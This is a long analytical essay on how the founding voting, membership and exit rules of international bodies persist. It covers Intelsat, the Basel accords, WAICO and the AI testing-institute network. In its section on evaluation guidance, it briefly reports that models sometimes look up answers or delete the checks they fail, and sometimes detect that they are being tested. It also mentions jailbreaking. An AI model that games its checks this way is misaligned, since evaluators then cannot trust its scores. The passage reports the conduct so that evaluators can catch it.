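In 1964 only the United States and the Soviet Union had launched satellites on their own rockets. The American government wanted a single worldwide satellite system for telephone calls and television. From the start, it planned to negotiate a quick interim arrangement first, then a permanent organization with more room for other countries' interests. The interim agreement, which opened for signature in Washington in August 1964, created the body that became Intelsat. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier.

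Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the voting rules. Each member paid a quota of the estimated $200 million cost and cast votes equal to its quota. Comsat had 61 percent, fifteen western European states together had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5 percent. On important matters, a proposal needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member had, or 73.5, so none could pass without Comsat and at least one European member.

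The Americans also secured an exception that could let Comsat act without European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on the satellites for the first global system, or on certain contracts, budgets and launches, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The exception did not cover the technical standards for ground stations, so Comsat still needed European support to set those.

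Newcomers could not end the American majority. When a state joined, the existing quotas shrank in proportion, but newcomers together could hold no more than 17 percent. Comsat's 61 percent share could therefore never fall below 50.6 percent. Comsat also managed the system, so it prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors.

Under the agreement, members had to consider permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and aim to have them in force a year later. But the agreement had no expiry date. If the talks failed, the interim terms would continue and the United States would keep its majority, which gave the other members little leverage in the negotiation.

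The negotiations took more than two years, and the permanent agreement came into force in February 1973, three years late. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis of votes** | Negotiated quotas | Each member's use of the satellites |
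| **Largest member's votes** | 61 percent at first, never below 50.6 | At most 40 percent |
| **Important decisions** | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| **General rules for approving ground stations** | Same weighted vote | Two-thirds of members voting, one vote each |

Under the new rules, Comsat alone could neither pass nor block a decision. Its 40 percent of the votes could deny the other governors a two-thirds majority, but they could still outvote it unless at least three of them took its side. It also needed at least three allies to pass a proposal. Its share of the votes kept falling as other countries' traffic grew, to about a quarter by the end of the 1970s. An international staff took over the management from Comsat, though the headquarters stayed in Washington.

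The United States could have prevented all this, because the new agreement needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, and Comsat still held more than half of the quotas. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which the research group describes as a rough note, suggests that the Americans could have built a system alone but wanted the good publicity of an international one. They also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since every call needs a ground station at both ends, and the foreign end belonged to state operators that could stay with cables or support a European satellite.

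Krasner's view that rules follow power explains only part of this. European governments still depended on American rockets when the United States gave up its majority. Their bargaining power came mainly from controlling the other half of each connection, which no founding rule had given them. The scheduled review also helped by making it normal to reopen the terms, much as the IAEA's promise to review its early safeguards rules made those easier to replace.

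Intelsat's voting rules changed much faster than its main technical standard. Early satellites sent such weak signals that a standard ground station needed a dish about 30 metres across, and this requirement outlasted the American majority. In the later 1970s Intelsat added a standard for dishes of about 11 metres, for countries with little traffic, and it did not relax the main standard until the 1980s. Smaller dishes suited poorer members, which now had equal votes on the general rules. But stronger satellites had also made smaller dishes possible, so the new voting rules may have had little to do with these changes.

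Founding terms can also change without a scheduled review. *Compensatory Layering and the Birth of the Multipurpose Multilateral IGO* (Long and Schulz, 2022) describes how the Commercial Bureau of the American Republics became the Pan American Union by 1910. The bureau had collected trade information under the US State Department since 1890. Latin American governments objected to Washington's control. The United States kept much of that control but repeatedly offered a wider mandate and partly revised the decision rules. Long and Schulz expect such bargains where members have no obvious alternative body, power is very unequal and members disagree about the design. Layering usually leaves the founders' structure in place, but here it changed the organization's purpose.

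### Basel: the rules spread first, the seats came later

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its membership but kept much of its main rule. Central bank governors from the G10, a group of eleven rich countries, set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid. Luxembourg also had a seat, and Spain became the thirteenth member country in 2001. The Committee decides by consensus. Its standards have no legal force, so each country must put them into its own law.

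The first capital standard began in January 1987, when the American and British authorities agreed on common rules for how much capital, meaning their own funds, banks must have to absorb losses. Foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London had reason to fear that the rules would soon apply to them. Japan and the other Committee members negotiated, and the Committee published an accord in July 1988. As in the two-bloc game, the early movers made others worse off if they refused. But Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealized gains on their shares as capital.

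The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half, so $100 million of them required $4 million. Loans to the governments of OECD countries required no capital, while foreign-currency loans to most other governments counted in full.

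This last distinction favoured members of the OECD. Turkey was a member and Singapore was not, so a bank had to hold capital against a dollar loan to Singapore's government but not against one to Turkey's. A long-term loan to a Singaporean bank required five times as much capital as one to a Turkish bank. South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, which made it cheaper for foreign banks to lend to Korean banks. Less than a year later, the country was running out of foreign currency.

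Non-members adopted the accord although no treaty was involved and the founders could not have compelled them. By the end of the 1990s more than a hundred countries used some version of it, though only a dozen had helped to write it. Non-members' banks wanted to borrow and open branches abroad, where regulators, lenders and credit-rating agencies looked at the 8 percent ratio. The IMF and the World Bank also began to assess countries against the Committee's principles for supervising banks. As more countries adopted the ratio, lenders became more familiar with it and more suspicious of banks without one.

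In 2004 the Committee published a second accord, Basel II, which replaced the OECD distinction with credit ratings. A government with a top rating now received a risk weight of zero whether or not it belonged to the OECD. The same thirteen countries made this change, five years before any large emerging economy joined the Committee. Outsiders had complained about the old rule, but it also measured risk badly for the members' own banks, which was probably reason enough to drop it.

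The financial crisis of 2008 led leaders of the G20, which includes the largest emerging economies, to call that November for the Committee to widen its membership. In March and June 2009 the Committee grew from 13 to 27 jurisdictions, adding China, India, Brazil, Russia and Saudi Arabia, among others. But every chair since then has come from a country that had a seat before 2009.

The new Committee published Basel III in December 2010. The crisis explains its much stricter rules better than the new members do. The minimum for common equity, the safest kind of capital, rose from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. The main quarrel was among older members. The United States, Britain and Switzerland wanted tough rules quickly, while Germany, France and Japan wanted lower requirements or more time. Some newcomers already demanded more capital than the old minimum. India,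 for example, required 9 percent, so it had little to gain by attacking the standard.

Newer members and poorer countries did get some adjustments. In 2011 the Committee eased the capital rules for trade finance, which matters most to low-income countries, and it later offered alternatives to countries with too few safe assets in their own currency to meet a new liquidity rule. The total minimum is still 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, as in 1988, though extra requirements have been added to it. The founders' figure survived the Committee's expansion largely because members found it easier to add buffers than to argue over the minimum. No influential member seems to have wanted to lower it, so the figure persisted but was not locked in.

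### Allies first

Intelsat and the Basel Committee are only two cases, both unusual. Statistical studies cover hundreds of bodies, but they examine who joins and what the founding treaties contain rather than the standards that members later write.

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, analysed the yearly membership of 164 states in 231 organizations with an economic role from 1949 to 2014. They tested whether states were more likely to belong to organizations that included their military allies, controlling for trade, income, democracy, distance and other influences. When the share of members allied with a state rose from 15 to 42 percent, its chance of belonging rose from about 35 to 41 percent. An alliance with the organization's largest economy raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

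Alliances mattered both when states founded organizations and when existing members admitted new ones, but had no clear effect on which states left. Davis and Pratt also estimated that 44 percent of membership decisions fitted a security motive better than a trade motive. Countries with similar interests tend to form alliances, trade with each other and join the same bodies, so the figures cannot prove that alliances cause membership. Comparing the same state and organization before and after the state's alliances changed gave a similar result, which makes coincidence less likely.

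Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, argues that founders deliberately write vague admission rules so that members can favour friends. The United States helped its Cold War allies Japan and South Korea join the postwar trade system, while the Soviet Union and China remained outside for decades. Because members seldom leave and are seldom expelled, an early choice of friends can shape an organization for a long time.

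This adds a second kind of selection bias. If existing members choose applicants who already share their interests, newcomers may accept the founding rules because they like them. The rules would then last without any lock-in, and the states that might have objected would not be members.

The findings apply least to the bodies with the widest reach. Davis and Pratt excluded organizations that any eligible state can join, such as the Universal Postal Union and the International Maritime Organization. The ITU and ICAO are similar, since any UN member can now join either one by accepting its treaty. Alliances are more relevant to bodies such as the Basel Committee and the OECD, whose members decide whom to admit.

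The OECD shows how political choices about membership can later shape a technical rule. Davis and Pratt cite Turkey, one of its first members in 1961 despite having little to contribute to economic coordination, as a case in which security mattered more than economics. Twenty-seven years later, the Basel accord gave loans to Turkey's government a zero risk weight because Turkey was an OECD member. The drafters used OECD membership, which other officials had decided for other reasons, because they needed a simple list of safe borrowers, not because they wanted to reward a military ally.

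### Who was there at the start

Another body of evidence, on race, covers 534 intergovernmental organizations between 1816 and 2014. It separates white-majority countries (European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and ten Latin American states) from all others. For each organization, researchers divided the white-majority share of the founders by the white-majority share of all states at the time. The International Criminal Court, for instance, began with 87 members, of which 44, or 51 percent, were white-majority countries. Such countries were 29 percent of all states at the time, so the ratio was about 1.7.

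Organizations with a high ratio at the start later admitted more white-majority countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a typical difference between organizations, raised a white-majority country's chance of joining by about 55 percent and lowered other countries' chance by about 20 percent. These estimates cover the period since 1949 and account for wealth, trade, alliances, democracy, region and colonial ties. The results were similar when the researchers left out Latin American countries. The evidence on which countries leave was much weaker.

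The researchers then asked whether old rules or present attitudes explained the pattern. If formal rules were responsible, informal organizations without such rules should show less of it. But in 260 informal organizations, the same increase raised white-majority countries' chance of joining by 83 percent. Recently founded organizations were no more balanced than old ones, and antiracist language in a founding treaty made no visible difference. The researchers concluded that persistent racial bias is a more likely cause than formal rules that outlived the attitudes behind them.

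Formal rules mattered to some extent. The increase for white-majority countries was 71 percent where admission needed a supermajority or unanimity, and 36 percent where it was easier. The comparison with informal bodies can rule out only path dependence that works through written rules, but habits and contacts can outlast their origins without such rules, as they did in the WHO's regional offices. Membership also depends on which states choose to join. Any state may join the International Criminal Court, so its lopsided membership cannot come from members turning others away, though some governments have stayed out or left because they see the court as biased.

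The useful finding for technical standards is that founders can influence who becomes a member later, even when the treaty binds no one. But the researchers measured only membership, not what members did with it. India, for example, sat on the IAEA's first Board but still lost most of the early votes on safeguards.

### Vetoes and exit clauses

Weak states can refuse to join an organization unless they are protected from strong states using it against them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, studied the founding treaties of organizations created between 1945 and 2005. The more unequal the founders were in power, the more often the treaty contained veto rights or a clause allowing members to leave. Treaties tended to use one of these protections in place of the other.

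*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a summary of the same research, gives the figures by voting rule. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of treaties that require unanimity, where every member already has a veto. They appear in 57 percent of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and in 77 percent of those that give some states more votes than others.

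An exit clause can protect a weak state. Suppose the state gains 5 from belonging, and the strong members want a new rule that would benefit them at its expense. If it can leave freely, they can take 4 but not 6, because at 6 it would leave. If it would lose 3 by leaving, for instance through damage to its reputation, they can take almost 8. In an earlier draft of *Insuring the weak*, Daßler and colleagues point out that a clause may work even if nobody uses it, because strong members limit their demands to keep the weak from leaving. An American adviser made the same argument about the IMF in the 1940s, when he called the right to leave "a brake" on countries with more votes.

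Intelsat's interim agreement fits the pattern because it combined very unequal votes with a right to leave on three months' notice, although a departing member had to pay its share of the costs of existing contracts. Weighted voting is also common in development banks and commodity agreements, whose members may want an exit for other reasons, such as an unpredictable market. The figures alone cannot show which reason mattered more to the negotiators.

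Exit clauses and vetoes have opposite effects on how long founding terms last. An exit clause pushes strong members to revise terms that others dislike, if they need those members to stay. A veto lets any member, including a weak one that benefits from the terms, keep them as they are. Inequality among founders can thus make a treaty harder to rewrite, even if the strongest founder never wanted that. Daßler and colleagues add that major powers whose control is slipping now use vetoes and exits themselves, although the drafters meant them for weak members.

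### From treaties to technical standards

None of these data sets tracks a technical standard. They can show that founders tend to gather allies, that later members resemble the early ones, and that unequal founders write treaties with more ways to block decisions or leave, but not whether any of this explains why a call sign, a landing system or an inspection ceiling survived. Membership and rules can also change at different times. Basel dropped the OECD distinction before outsiders had seats, and Intelsat kept its large dishes after the Americans lost their majority.

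A direct test would need a list of standards from many bodies, showing which members wrote each one, every later attempt to change it, and why any of those attempts failed. ISO's records might be a place to start, because ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard. But a vote to confirm could mean either that members liked the standard or that they thought replacing it would cost too much.

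## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization was still preparing to start work in November 2026, so nobody can yet judge it by the standards it sets. But the agreement specifies who votes, who pays, who may join and how many states must ratify it before the organization exists. Similar terms had effects for decades at ICAO and the IAEA.

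### A Chinese proposal

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Its founding text was ready for signature less than a year later, while the IAEA's Statute took almost three years from Eisenhower's speech.

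The 2026 conference opened the day after the signing and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Only 29 countries signed the agreement at first. *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by China's state television channel 央视新闻, lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

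If the founding coalition means the states that negotiated the first rules, it may be much smaller than that. Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law who has written a commentary on the agreement, describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The eight countries that signed at the end of July accepted a text that the others had signed two weeks earlier.

### Who signed and who stayed away

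SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that tracks Chinese standardization on behalf of European standards bodies, lists 37 of the members. It puts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia).

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia are not on the list, and neither is any member of the European Union. Many countries that are not close American allies are also missing, including India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Singapore. India is the only one of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group, that did not sign. Davis and Pratt found that allies tend to join together, and WAICO's membership partly fits that pattern. But the signatories also include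 Indonesia, Kenya and Vietnam, which try to stay on good terms with both China and the United States.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Their combined population is closer to 40 percent of the world total, and more than two in five of those people live in China. Apart from China, no member has a company among the leading developers of AI. China faced no rival in Shanghai comparable to Britain, which could argue against the American plan at Chicago in 1944.

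Magliveras doubts that the absence of Western states troubles the organizers, who he thinks were aiming at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. He also expects some governments will never join, because they already have their own binding AI rules, as the EU does.

### Three ratifications

WAICO comes into being once three states have ratified the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, making China the first state to ratify (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called this a sign of China's sincerity and invited more countries to join, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026).

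Three ratifications is a very low threshold. The Chicago Convention needed 26, and the IAEA's Statute needed 18, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear states. Magliveras points out that a low threshold lets the organization start early but puts its future in doubt if few other states ratify.

It could also decide who writes the next set of rules. The agreement leaves the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, to adopt its own rules of procedure and financial regulations and to set each member's contribution. If the Council met as soon as three states had ratified, two of them could make all these decisions, and signatories that ratified later would need a two-thirds majority to change them. This would be what Farrell and Klemperer call excess early power, and it could happen even if the founding treaty favoured no one. China has a good reason to wait for more members,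 though, because it presents WAICO as a body for developing countries, and rules written by two governments would undermine that claim.

### Eighteen votes out of thirty-eight

WAICO has only two organs, the Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, so the founders have no reserved seats. By contrast, only a minority of members sit on ICAO's Council or the IAEA's Board. WAICO's Council elects its chair at a yearly plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account, and can set up subsidiary bodies.

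The Council tries to decide by consensus. If members cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. Each member, including China, has one vote.

With 38 members, two-thirds is 25.3, so the quorum is 26. If 26 members attend and all vote, two-thirds is 17.3, so a decision needs 18 votes. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

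| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 100 | 67 | 45 | 67 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. But two-thirds of 20 is 13.3 and two-thirds of two is 1.3, so both have to be rounded up. His figures would be right only if one of the members present abstained and the Council, like the UN General Assembly, treated an abstention as not voting. Whatever the size of the organization, slightly more than four-ninths of the members can decide for all of them, because two-thirds of two-thirds is four-ninths.

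When all 38 members attend, 13 votes against can defeat a proposal. The 13 African members on SESEC's list could therefore block one if they voted together. They could also prevent a meeting from making decisions by not attending, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of the quorum. China alone can do neither, and it is formally much weaker than Comsat was at Intelsat, even after 1973.

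China's advantages are that it proposed the organization, will host the Secretariat and will probably be one of the largest funders. Older secretariats rarely gave their hosts much influence over standards, but none of those hosts had also launched the organization. The members had not yet chosen WAICO's leaders when SESEC wrote. The first head of the Secretariat may matter more than any voting rule. So may the chair, since someone has to judge, as in 3GPP, when members have exhausted every effort to agree.

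### Who pays

Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. The UPU has sorted its members into paying classes since the 1870s. It now has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

A scale like this can leave one member paying a large part of the budget. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of two, China would cover 50 of 124 units, or about 40 percent, and still have one vote in 38. Intelsat linked votes to money, but WAICO does not, so a large contributor has to seek influence through staff, projects or the threat to pay less.

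The agreement also lets WAICO accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and private individuals, provided the Council approves each source and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. WAICO can earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services to members and others. A Chinese AI company could pay for a training programme in Africa under WAICO's name if the Council agreed. Such funding could shape what the organization does even though it falls outside the scale of contributions.

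### Joining, leaving and amending

Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application, unlike at the ITU and ICAO. If the ordinary voting rule applies, 13 of the 38 members could block an applicant. Georgia and Russia broke off diplomatic relations in 2008, but both are founding members because signing at the start required no approval. A state in Georgia's position that applied later would need to win a vote. WAICO's rule therefore leaves members the freedom Davis describes to favour friendly states.

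A member can leave with at least a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes. Intelsat's interim agreement required only three months' notice. The right to leave gives small members some protection against being outvoted, as Daßler and colleagues would expect. It protects them less if WAICO supplies training and technology they can't easily get elsewhere.

Magliveras does not discuss how members can amend the agreement, although the IAEA's amendment clause has delayed an expansion of its Board since 1999. If an amendment to WAICO's agreement needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, 26 governments would have to repeat the process that China completed in November, which would make the founding terms hard to change. If a Council vote is enough, as few as 18 members could rewrite them.

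### The clause on technical standards

The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian uses of AI and gives it six functions. WAICO is meant to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help members build their own skills and institutions, and promote joint research and open-source software. It is also meant to support the UN's work on AI governance and cooperate with other organizations. Its remaining function is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

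Aligning standards could mean that members agree on one format for labelling AI-generated video, so a label added in Brazil would work in Indonesia. It could also mean a common test that a medical chatbot must pass before hospitals use it. The six functions do not include a power like that of ICAO's Council, whose standards apply to every member that does not object. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. Until WAICO's Council tries to do so, the clause is better understood as permission to work on standards than as authority to impose them.

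Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a statement, made before WAICO existed, in which that group's leaders called for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". WAICO's agreement lists the same three subjects in the same order. India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization but did not sign WAICO's agreement in Shanghai, so the phrase can hardly have been the obstacle. China and its partners already had agreed wording when they wrote the treaty, much as West Germany could cite the preamble of the NPT when it negotiated the safeguards rules.

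### Rules, training or technology

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organization's aims as international cooperation and governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair" for all humanity. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, adds the complaint that developing countries are badly underrepresented in existing arrangements. The complaint has some basis, as the first Basel accord and the IEC's committee secretariats show.

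Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, sees WAICO as a way to make Chinese norms seem normal. He is one of three contributors to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from a Slovak institute that studies Asia. The norm that worries him most is "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control its own part of the internet, which he thinks sets human rights law aside. In his account, WAICO can promote such norms without replacing any existing body. It can bring governments together, train officials and work on technical standards, and its members can then argue for the same approach in more influential bodies. He also thinks China's leadership of AI governance is so far more an ambition than a fact.

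Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, says that on present evidence WAICO mostly brings together work China already does with individual countries. She thinks most observers are wrong to start by treating it as a body for writing rules. Xi Jinping has promised training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A state with little AI of its own would probably value these more than a seat in a drafting group. Blablová also suggests that China may gain a group of states that regularly support its positions at the UN.

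China's emphasis has moved in the direction she describes. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu put technical and ethical guidelines first. In November 2026 Guo Jiakun instead promised practical cooperation and help with building skills in developing countries. The three work priorities in SESEC's account are skills and access to AI, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN, and none of them is about writing standards.

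This supports Blablová's view of what WAICO will do first, but it does not refute Caster, because training officials is one of the channels he lists. An official who takes a course in Shanghai on testing AI systems is likely to bring the Chinese test home. A course can also reach officials before their ministry has its own rules, and Büthe and Mattli stress this kind of early involvement. Blablová and Caster disagree mainly about whether the training is a way to spread norms or the organization's purpose. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

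Blablová expects norms to spread more through equipment and models than through documents. Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the third contributor, thinks China wants such models to become the world's default. She adds that companies that give their models away struggle to make money from them, so the strategy may not last.

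If member governments build public services on these models, they will train staff, adapt software and sign contracts around them. Switching might still be cheaper than replacing a landing system, because a government can often run a different open model on the same computers. The supplier also cannot withdraw a model that the government has already downloaded. The cost of leaving would therefore depend on how much a ministry had built around one model, which WAICO's agreement does not control.

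Safety testing may show how much smaller members can achieve with their votes. According to Blablová, studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Members that rely on Chinese models have a practical interest in a demanding common test, which Chinese developers might have to change their products to pass. Members could adopt such a test over China's objection because China has no veto.

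## The AI institute network, the standards committees and the UN process

If WAICO's smaller members want a common safety test, they will need an agreed way to run it. Ten governments outside WAICO published guidance on running tests in July 2026, the same month as the signing in Shanghai. The United Nations opened its first Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the signing. A committee of ISO and the IEC has been writing AI standards since 2018. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing on that summer's meetings.

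### Ten testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Their technical staff test the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. A year later, the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each and typically spent about $10 million a year, while Britain's had about $65 million, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the think tank CSIS.

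The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of these institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That September, the American government named Kenya as the last of the first ten members. The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Italy and Germany signed the network's founding statement but are represented only through the European Union. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

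The network has no treaty. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes a "forum" with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The text on each area contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no rules on voting, staff or new members. CSIS observed that, by default, members therefore shared leadership and either acted by consensus or opted in to projects.

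Several people suggested firmer rules at the time. CSIS proposed giving members influence in proportion to their contributions, which would have favoured the United States and Britain, and requiring newcomers to show some expertise. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, discussed permanent and rotating seats, observers and the difficulty of including China. Members can presumably admit anyone they all accept, but they had added nobody by July 2026. India is still not a member, although members arranged to meet at its AI summit in February 2026. China launched its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, mainly to represent it in international discussions, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025).

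The network had no treaty to amend, so its members could change its purpose quickly. In San Diego in December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The two leading institutes had already dropped the word from their names, with Britain's becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the British role as one for 2026, so the members may need to choose a coordinator for 2027.

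The United States has stayed in the network but changed its stated reasons. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce described the network as an effort to advance "the science of AI safety". CAISI's parent agency now says it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)).

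### How to run a test

*Best Practice* (2026) is the first joint guidance from the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside evaluators who test language models for governments and companies. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator uses a test someone else has written.

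The guidance does not cover several harder kinds of testing, namely tests of agents that use tools over many steps, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way or how much it helps a person carry out a task. The members have therefore agreed on what is probably the least disputed part of testing. They plan to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain, Singapore and Japan have already led a joint trial of agent tests, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)).

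An evaluator should first write down why the test is necessary and exactly which ability it measures. They should then choose a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, that is hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and consider whether the models saw the questions in training.

The evaluator then divides the questions into three sets that do not overlap. With 200 questions, for example, four might be used for first experiments, 146 for tuning (trying different prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can) and 50 for the final score. The evaluator should not look at those 50 before the final scoring. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. The guidance calls this practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

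It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score as a rule of thumb, though the number of questions matters more than the percentage. It also recommends that evaluators report how uncertain a score is. The table shows why, for a model that answers 60 percent of the final questions correctly when the final set is a quarter of the benchmark.

| Questions in the benchmark | Questions in the final set | Likely range of the model's true score (95 percent confidence) |
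|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 46 to 74 percent |
| 1,000 | 250 | 54 to 66 percent |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 58 to 62 percent |

With the smallest benchmark, a model that scores 60 percent and one that scores 70 percent could be equally good.

Scoring rules can matter even more. Some tests count a question as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt would score about 20 percent with one attempt and 67 percent with five. Under the guidance, evaluators should therefore record the number of attempts, the effort setting of reasoning models, the company that ran the model and whether its safeguards were on.

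If a language model grades the answers, the evaluator should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgement. Evaluators should also read transcripts, because models sometimes look up the answers online or delete the checks they fail. Some models write that they are probably being tested. Evaluators should report this, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

The United States no longer chairs the network, but the guidance builds on an American draft, by CAISI, and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. As at ICAO in 1946, the Americans came to the negotiation with work already done. But the guidance uses the British term "capability elicitation" rather than CAISI's "performance optimisation", and the software it recommends, Inspect and Moonshot, comes from Britain and Singapore. Evaluators who write their tests for one of these programs will add to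 its user base, although both are free and moving a set of questions to another program would be fairly easy.

The guidance is voluntary, but laws or contracts could give it force. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that follow its safety chapter to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and the guidance describes ways to do that.

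In February 2026, the members left several questions open, including how much evaluators should publish and whether every test should start from a theory of how harm could occur. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to begin with the decision that their results will inform. The network has not adopted either position as joint guidance.

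### An American secretariat for AI standards

ISO and the IEC write standards for information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1. At its October 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, 18 national standards bodies, including those of the United States, China, Russia and India, voted unanimously to create a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. The resolution, which the IEC (2017) circulated for approval, made the American member, ANSI, the secretariat and named an American, Wael Diab, as chair. China had expressed interest in a vice-chair's post and offered to host the first meeting, which took place in Beijing in April 2018.

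ISO still lists both American appointees, with ANSI as the secretariat and Diab as chair until the end of 2027. ISO's board has also appointed an ANSI nominee, Laura Lindsay, to chair the parent committee from 2027 to 2029 (ISO, 2026). China has led the working group on computing methods since it began. In November 2024 the heads of the other four permanent groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

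SC 42 has been much easier to join than the network of institutes. By December 2022 it had 52 national bodies (ANSI, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization*, 2022), almost three times as many as had voted to create it. The European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO and others can read its documents and contribute, but they have no vote.

Each country's national standards body has one vote, and companies take part through the national delegations. Members try to reach consensus on a draft. The final draft then goes to all the national bodies for a vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Abstentions do not count.

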